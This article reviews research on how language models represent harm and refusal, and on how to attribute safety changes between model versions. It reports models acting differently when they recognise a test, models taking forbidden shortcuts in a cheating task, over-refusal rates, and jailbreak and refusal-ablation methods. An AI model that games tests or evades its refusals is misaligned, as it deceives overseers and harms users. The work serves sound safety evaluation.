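In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in many open models. Ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness. This was easy to assume because Arditi's team had estimated the direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones.

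### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally mark the end of the user's text. Those tokens are the same for every request, so they add no information about harm, but refusal seemed to depend on them.

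The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, just before the answer begins. The model has processed the whole request by both positions. The researchers located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and another of harmless requests that it had answered, then checked which cluster its mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, with the answered harmful requests closer to the harmless cluster and the refused harmless requests closer to the harmful one.

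This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. But steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two had different roles.

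To separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a request to make a cake from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

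The experiment is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a typical refusal word, so steering towards refusal favors "No" whether or not it changes the model's judgment of harm. When a reader asked about this online, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that "refusal" in this experiment meant answering "No", and said that the refusal direction may produce refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

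### Latent Guard and its critics

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the representation at the last instruction token. At every layer, it compares a new request's activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. It flags the request if, averaged over the layers, the activation is more similar to the harmful average. On persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen 2's safety training, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed.

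But the persuasion prompts were all harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran a stricter test on 15 models, using both harmful and harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak prompts that put both kinds of request in the same jailbreak style, Latent Guard had a Youden's J between 0.04 and 0.22, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3.

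Mishra and colleagues did confirm that the two positions carry different information. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model they calculated an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that it refused has a higher harm score than one that it answered. Their disagreement statistic is

Π = AUROC_A + AUROC_B − 1

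Π is 0 if both models give every prompt the same score, because scores that fit A's refusals well must then fit B's equally badly. Π is positive if each model's scores follow its own decisions. The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. So scores at the last instruction token mostly reflect information about the request that the models share, while scores at the last template token reflect what each model is about to do.

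The shared signal was fragile. The next table shows median results on prompts reworded to hide harm or to make harmless requests sound alarming. All trained detectors used the same 2,000 training examples of each kind. In the last column, each detector is set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refuses.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.65 | 24.1% |
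| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Classifier using word frequencies only | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Classifier using a separate text-embedding model | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The probe caught about as many harmful prompts as the model refused, and about as many as an embedding classifier that never saw the model's activations. It clearly beat the classifier only on persuasion prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. These results give little support to the idea that models recognize much more harm than they refuse. Latent Guard caught 44% at the last template token, but there it mostly measures the model's inclination to refuse. Part of its lead also came from faulty labels. Mishra and colleagues audited 135 harmful prompts that phrase matching had counted as answered, and only 13 of the replies gave harmful help.

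Internal measurements can have a ceiling effect too. On ordinary test prompts, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 (equivalent to a d′ of about 4.1). Two model versions that both score 0.998 on these prompts may still differ on reworded ones.

### Several refusal directions with one effect

A single direction is too simple a description of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

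Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Their effects differed more under ablation. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests. A developer who tracks only the safety direction could therefore miss changes in other kinds of refusal.

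### Training that ties recognition to refusal

If a model represents a request as harmful but still complies, training could strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Among successful jailbreaks, a role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while an attack that disguised requests as code suppressed both.

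Their method adds a penalty to training. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. The penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The penalty for harmful prompts is zero only when both similarities reach the margin m, so training pushes the model to activate both directions on these prompts. Training also penalises the model for activating either direction on harmless prompts. The same penalties apply to activations during the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the model often represents content as harmful while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request.

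The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. For d′ and c, every non-harmful answer counts as a refusal.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| Example refusals and harmless answers | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.72 | −0.15 |
| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 1.53 | −0.73 |
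| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.14 | 0.24 |

Ordinary training mostly lowered the criterion, c, while HARC more than doubled d′. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, HARC's rate was slightly above the original model's (8.1% against 7.4%), but d′ still rose from 1.62 to 2.73. HARC and the copy trained on example refusals used the same data, so the data can't explain the difference between them. But the coupling penalty may not explain all of it, because HARC also penalizes departures from the original model's answers to harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues reduced over-refusal with a similar penalty and matched prompts.

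HARC strengthens recognition that the model already has, so it helped little with requests disguised as code, which barely activated either direction. Attack success for those requests fell only from 35% to 29%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues start from the same diagnosis in *LLM-VA*. They find that the directions representing the judgment of safety and the decision to respond are nearly perpendicular, and they edit the weights directly to align them.

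### When tools raise the refusal threshold

The link can also weaken while the weights stay the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in settings where they could call software tools. All eight refused less often when they could call tools. The table shows four of them.

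| Model | Conversation only | Tools visible, reply in text | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The conversational test had a ceiling effect. The two Qwen models were 0.3 points apart on it and 24 points apart when told to use the tools.

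Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests well in both settings, so the models had not lost the information. But among requests with the same harm score, the models refused fewer when tools were involved. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that, in a tool setting, a model must represent a request as much more harmful before it refuses. The representation of harm did change somewhat, because partly different neurons contributed to it in the two settings. A judge model labeled the conversations, whereas a program checked for the relevant tool calls. This difference in scoring could explain some of the drop from 94% to 10%, but hardly all of it.

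Two model versions can therefore represent harm equally well in conversation and still differ as agents, so a developer's comparison should cover both settings.

### What post-training does to the use of a representation

The tool study compared settings within one model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained base models with their post-trained versions. The tasks were to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, and whether a statement was true, so the results apply to harm only by analogy.

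On authorship, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the d′ of these answers by 0.34 on average. On negated statements, post-training improved the answers. Several base models had answered poorly, even though probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model.

A shift in the criterion can't explain answers that are worse than chance. It changes how often a model answers "AI", but it can't make the model rate human texts as more AI-like than actual AI texts. The models must have used the information wrongly, and post-training changed how they used it.

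Laubrock located the change by copying activations between versions. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but copying the activations of the text itself did not. In some models, the text's own activations also mattered in the earlier layers, so the representation did not stay completely fixed. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to one model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. A small amount of training can evidently improve how a model uses a representation on one kind of input and worsen it on another.

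### Comparing two versions from the inside

These methods can be combined to find out what changed between an old and a new version:

1. Choose harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, including reworded ones. Use half to estimate directions and half to test them, and record both versions' answers.
2. In each version, estimate a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token.
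3. Measure how well each version's harmfulness direction separates the test prompts.
4. Compare how often the versions refuse prompts with the same harm score.

For the third step, the developer can use an internal counterpart of d′, the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless projection, divided by their standard deviation σ:

d_internal = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / σ

For the fourth, the developer puts both versions' harm scores on a common scale, such as standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, and fits a curve to the refusals:

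P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − τ)))

Here s is the harm score, τ is the score at which the model refuses half the time, and k is how steeply refusals rise around that point. The main patterns are:

| Internal separation | Refusals at a given harm score | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Better recognition of harm |
| Same | More at every score (lower τ) | Wider refusal |
| Same | Fewer at low scores, more at high scores (higher k) | Better use of existing recognition |

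A noisier harm score also flattens the curve, so a change in k is convincing only if the probes are about equally accurate in both model versions.

Estimating the refusal direction is hardest near the ceiling. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so that the direction doesn't also capture harmfulness. Joad and colleagues use 32 prompts per group. If a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, getting 32 answers takes about 1,600 prompts. Harder prompts reduce that number, and harmless prompts that the model sometimes refuses can provide a second estimate.

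### A worked case: preference training on Dolci

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made part of such a comparison in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained models on example answers from Dolci, an open dataset from the team behind the OLMo models, then used pairs of answers from the same dataset for preference training. The old and new versions are the checkpoints before and after preference training.

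They first used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% when made for particular kinds of prompt. These narrower predictions can distinguish data that rewards refusing unsafe requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. Both the answers and the test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate on other data.

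The audit found that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. After preference training, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful prompts, fewer ordinary harmless prompts, and fewer of XSTest's safe questions. H and F both fell, so c rose. Based on behavior alone, this suggests a higher threshold for refusing rather than worse recognition of harm.

Bhalla and colleagues then steered each model along the refusal direction at increasing strengths and measured how often it refused. They used one direction estimated before preference training and another estimated afterwards. If only the new direction works on the new model, training has moved the direction, but if neither works well, the link to refusal is weaker. They found some of both in models that they had steered towards refusal during training to try to preserve it. The old direction lost much of its effect,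 and the new one recovered only part of it. Subtracting a measure of the unwanted behavior from the training reward was the most consistent method for raising refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones low.

A developer would also need to measure a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token in the checkpoints from before and after preference training. If the direction separated reworded harmful and harmless prompts equally well in both, the loss of refusals would come from a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing. If it separated them less well after training, preference training would have damaged recognition too, and making the model refuse more often in general would not repair that.

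### Limits of looking inside

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording, so the activations will contain some trace of the difference even if it has no effect on the answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal depends on a narrow representation of harm that is nearly perpendicular to the model's broader representation of moral content. A probe for morality could therefore become more accurate between versions without any change in refusals. Steering or copying activations gives better evidence that the model uses the information, provided that a random direction of the same strength does not have the same effect.

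Directions also change during training. Chua and colleagues re-estimated theirs every 200 steps because the old ones no longer fitted the model. According to *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions from any post-training checkpoint steer the finished model much more effectively than directions from pretraining. An old probe can therefore make a new version look worse at recognising harm when only the direction representing harm has changed. It can also make a new version look better than it is. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training against a fixed probe moved the activations across the probe's boundary, but the models' output stayed largely harmful and the harm was still easy to detect in the activations. Developers should re-estimate the directions for each version and avoid judging a model with a probe that was used to train it.

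Most outsiders can't do any of this for leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights, but they can ask a model whether a request is harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had each model classify the goals behind its attack prompts as harmful or harmless without carrying them out. Nearly all models rated every goal harmful, which suggests that later failures occurred because safeguards failed, not because the models didn't recognize the goals as harmful. But the test counted a refusal to classify as a "harmful" rating, so a model that refused everything would have passed. The test also stated the goals plainly, and a model may recognize a plain request but miss the same request in disguise. Laubrock's results are another reason for caution, because a model's answer to a direct question can be wrong even when its activations contain the right one.

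## Attributing a change to the safety training

When a new version of a model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, its developer will usually credit the latest round of safety training. That is a causal claim. It means that if the developer had made every other change but skipped this round, the improvement would have been smaller or absent. The claim rests on four premises:

| Premise | What can make it false |
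|---|---|
| The versions behave differently in ordinary use | The models recognize the test and behave differently during it |
| The difference is real | Chance, a changed judge, or answers that the judge can't interpret |
| The difference lies in the weights | A new system prompt, external filters, or another model answering |
| The safety round caused it | General capability gains or other post-training |

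### Models that recognize a test

If a new model version detects tests more reliably and refuses more often when it detects one, its safety score can rise even though its users see no change.

Anthropic tracks test awareness in its automated behavioral audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 32% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

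The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction or size. For a comparison of versions, the missing number matters more than the published one. If a model recognizes a share a of test prompts, and recognition raises its refusal rate by δ, then its test score exceeds its refusal rate in ordinary use by

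bias = a × δ

Suppose a rises from 35% to 43% between versions. If δ is five points in both, this raises the new version's score by only 0.4 points. If δ instead grows from five points to 25, the score rises by nine points, even though the model treats its users no differently.

Anthropic measured how test awareness affected the behavior of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of test awareness modestly increased misaligned behavior, including cooperation with misuse. The published rate of test awareness for that model was about 29%, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. That rate counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test,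 so it may not be comparable with the later rates.

An outside experiment suggests that δ can change a lot between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden shortcut.

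| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The new version cheats 23 points less often than the old one when the prompt omits the line that gives the test away, and 46 points less often when the prompt includes it. A tester whose prompts revealed the test would therefore report twice the improvement. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

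Awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, on long agent tasks in which the model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's result, since the line about a benchmark of agent behavior also hints at the objective.

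Neither experiment measured refusals of harmful requests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), which comes closer, describes steering open-weight models towards or away from test awareness while tracking their behavior on safety tasks. The summary published as *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports a significant effect that differed from model to model. One possibility it raises is that a model complies more readily with a harmful request when it believes nothing real is at stake. In that case, a more aware version would score worse on H than its behavior outside tests warrants.

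Safety training may teach models to notice tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a small training run meant to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims. Test awareness rose during the run even though the team had removed the training examples that showed it. A round of safety training could therefore be the real cause of a higher test score and still help users less than the score suggests.

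### Incoherent answers

Chance or a change of judge can produce a false difference between two versions. A tester can address both problems by running the two versions again and having one judge grade all the answers. But that judge can still treat the versions unequally if one of them no longer writes sensible answers.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues studied how harmless training affects safety in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks such as math and reading comprehension, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen 3 4B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Qwen 3 8B's rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

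Much of the apparently serious loss of safety in these figures was a loss of the ability to write an answer. The ARC training had taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they often did the same when someone asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard 3 rated many of these answers unsafe, even though a bare "B" gives a criminal no help.

The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. For an answer of N tokens,

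perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

where p is the probability that a separate language model, in this case GPT-2, gives each token. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and garbled text has high perplexity. For Qwen 3 4B, the two measures rose together, so the least coherent copies also looked the most harmful. Perplexity can also be high for sensible but unusual text, so testers should read a sample of the answers before discarding them.

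Even when a model's answers are coherent, a developer who uses one benchmark and one judge could report either an improvement or a decline in safety, depending on which they choose. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems, the final model gave unsafe answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench but more often on another set of harmful prompts. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general instructions, its rate of unsafe answers fell while its rate of compliance rose.

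A commercial release is unlikely to give single-letter answers, but formatting can still distort its scores, as probably happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on BBQ. The check matters most for the small fine-tuned models that researchers use to isolate the effects of safety training.

### Filters, routing and system prompts

Users of a commercial model interact with a whole system. The weights produce the answers, but a system prompt guides those answers, filters can block a request or an answer, and some requests may go to a different model. The prompt, filters, and routing can each change while the weights stay the same.

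SecureBio now runs its biology benchmark regularly on released models, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) documents a large change of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, an increase of about 28 prompts. It refused about 99% of the harmful prompts both times.

The false-alarm rate F fell from 62.7% to 43.3%, which raises d′ from about 2.0 to 2.5. SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks at the API level, where filters operate outside the model. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, and wrote on November 9 that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives since Fable 5.1's release. That statement doesn't mention Opus 5.5, but it is consistent with the results, and there is no evidence that the weights changed. If the same figures had come from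 two successive models, they would look like evidence that training had improved detection.

Filters also explain two other changes. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 88.5% to about 80% in a month because the API blocked fewer requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had earlier risen from 46% to 74%. Its refusals were all written answers at first, but almost all were API blocks later. This rise was Marshall and colleagues' best example of a model refusing more harmful prompts without answering fewer harmless ones. It probably came from better filtering, so developers shouldn't take it as evidence of what safety training can do.

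A strong filter can create its own ceiling effect. If it blocks a share b of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share m of the rest, then

H = b + (1 − b)m

With b at 95%, raising m from 60% to 80% raises H only from 98% to 99%. A test of the whole system would therefore barely show that the model has become much better at refusing what gets through.

Sometimes the answer comes from a model other than the one being tested. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company warned that this would sometimes catch harmless requests, and estimated that queries would be rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share is probably much higher in a biology or cybersecurity test, which consists largely of such topics. A tester who records every answer as Fable 5's would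 be measuring a mixture of two models.

Users can at least see that switch. For a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI, Anthropic initially planned to alter queries and steer the model without telling the user. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it reversed this within 48 hours of a strong public reaction. Under the original plan, outside testers could not have reliably distinguished such intervention from the model's own tendency to withhold help.

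A new system prompt matters because system prompts mostly move the refusal threshold, as Gupta and Tanwisuth showed. It is easier to control for in an API test, because the tester can usually give both versions the same prompt. In a consumer app, the company can change the prompt at any time.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much of this outsiders can find out. It defines a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behavior that the provider hasn't publicly tied to a named version and date. The paper scores nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

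| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Permit outside benchmarking in their terms | 3 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they tested | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that they serve the tested model | 0 |

Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document behavior changes in existing versions. Release notes cover launches and prices much more reliably.

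The same model name can refer to a succession of systems. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across 10 documented releases. Even detailed safety reports can leave the version unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which of the dated API snapshots OpenAI tested. Anthropic is the only company to name a fixed snapshot, but its customers still can't verify that the weights, system prompt and filters they receive match the ones in the report.

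One author scored from public documents and the other checked the scores, so individual scores may contain errors. The finding that there is no way to verify the served model is firmer, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. They also found evidence that verification is feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing in it has changed.

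Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should have to re-evaluate a system when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts. The provider would also have to record changes to filters, system prompts or routing in a public log within a set period. With such a log, SecureBio could have looked up the date of the Opus 5.5 filter change instead of inferring the change from blocked requests.

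### Capability gains and other training

Even if a change in the weights did change the model's behavior, the safety training may not be responsible. A new version is often built on a better pretrained model, and greater general capability alone may help it detect disguised requests.

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied "safetywashing", the presentation of general capability gains as safety progress. For each of many models, they combined the scores on capability benchmarks into a single number. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed that number, and argued that safety research should concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

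Later work has used parts of this idea. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for common factors behind benchmark scores, but only among safety benchmarks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues included capability when they compared individual models before and after fine-tuning.

A correlation with capability is a reason to doubt a safety score, but it can't show how much of one version's gain came from capability. The companies with the most capable models also tend to do the most safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability had no effect on refusals.

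Other post-training is an equally plausible cause. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on grade-school math, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, although the training contained no safety data. The same training raised Llama 3.2 1B's rate from 9.4% to 11.2%. A developer who gave the Qwen model math and safety training at the same time could easily credit the safety training with an improvement that came from the math training.

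In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in safety after fine-tuning come from the content of the data or from the process of fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on general questions with answers written by people, and another on the same questions with the model's own answers. The second copy complied with far fewer harmful requests than the first and was only slightly less safe than the original model, so most of the first copy's loss of safety came from the content of the human-written answers.

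### Sibling models with and without the safety data

A developer can separate the effect of the safety round from everything else that changed by training sibling models that are identical except for that round, and four siblings are enough. In this example, "base" means the model with all its other training, and every number is made up.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base, no safety round | 90% | 6% | 2.84 | 0.14 |
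| Old base, safety round | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| New base, no safety round | 95% | 3% | 3.53 | 0.12 |
| New base, safety round | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |

Users see only the first and last models. Between those two releases, H rises by eight points and F falls by one, which is good evidence of better detection. A developer with no sibling models to compare would probably attribute the improvement to the safety training.

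The results for the other two models support a different explanation. On the new base, the safety round raises H by three points but also raises F by two, and nearly all of its effect comes from lowering the criterion. Lowering the criterion alone would have brought the new base to an H of 98% with an F of about 7%. With the safety round, F is 5% at the same H, so the round also improved detection a little. Most of the gain in d′ came from the new base, which would have raised H and lowered F on its own.

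The round of safety training adds five points to H on the old base model and three on the new one, so there is no single answer to how much of the eight-point rise it caused. Part of this difference comes from the ceiling effect. Measured by c, the round has the same effect on both bases, a fall of 0.32. For a release decision, the effect on the new base matters more, since that is the model people will use.

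A developer short of computing power can train only the two models on the new base, one of which it is releasing anyway. Comparing them shows what the safety training round did to the new version, but not how much the base contributed. Separating capability gains from other post-training would add another factor and double the number of siblings from four to eight.

#### Random variation in training

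Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, and models near the ceiling probably vary less, but the gap is three times the three-point effect in the example.

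Suppose that runs of the same recipe typically differ from their average by 1.5 points. With k runs per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is

SE = 1.5 × √(2/k)

With one training run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so a three-point effect is 1.4 standard errors. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.95 points, and the same effect is 3.2 standard errors. Testing a single pair of models on more prompts can't replace the additional training runs, because it measures those two models more precisely but doesn't show how much the difference would vary if both were trained again.

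#### A fair control

Leaving out the safety data also makes the training shorter, so a better control replaces that data with the same amount of ordinary data, as Gupta, Shah and Zhang did, or with the model's own answers, as Fraser and colleagues did. Ordinary data can change refusals too, so the choice of replacement matters. All the models being compared then need the same system prompt, the same judge and no external filters. A perplexity check will show whether any of them has stopped writing coherent answers.

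The design can't rule out test awareness. If the safety round taught the model to recognize tests, only the siblings that went through the round will have learned to do so, and the effect on their scores will look like a safety gain. The developer can test for this by suppressing awareness in all four models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by using prompts from real conversations.

### Who can run these comparisons

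| Comparison | Outsiders who can run it |
|---|---|
| Two fixed snapshots, with the same system prompt and judge | API customers, if the terms allow it and the old snapshot is still available |
| Filters on and off | Organizations with special access |
| With and without all harmlessness training | Evaluators who receive both versions from the developer |
| With and without the latest safety round | Anyone for open models with public training data, but only the developer for most commercial models |

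Comparing snapshots takes little effort, but the filters around a snapshot can change even when the snapshot doesn't. Someone who tested Opus 5.5 on October 29 and its successor a week later could have mistaken the filter change between those dates for a difference between the models. Testers should run both versions on the same day and record requests the filters blocked separately from those the model refused.

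Terms of service are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on building competing products. Providers may never enforce such a ban against an academic tester, but Anthropic used one to cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing.

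Claude Fable and Claude Mythos offer an unusual chance to study the effect of filters because they have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers under the same instructions, the filters are the likely reason. However, organizations must apply for Mythos through verification programs for life sciences or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos also keeps some safeguards, so the comparison shows only the effect of the safeguards that Anthropic relaxed.

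A few outside evaluators come closer to the sibling design. Anthropic gives some of them a version of a model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Comparing the two versions would show the combined effect of all the harmlessness training. To isolate the effect of the latest round, an evaluator would need a sibling that had every earlier round but not that one.

Most pre-release testing gives outsiders less than this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research using API access and information from Anthropic. Its observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and METR refers to the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early" in another report. An evaluator who tested refusals with the same access could describe how that snapshot behaved, but would have to rely on the developer to explain which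 part of its training caused the behavior.
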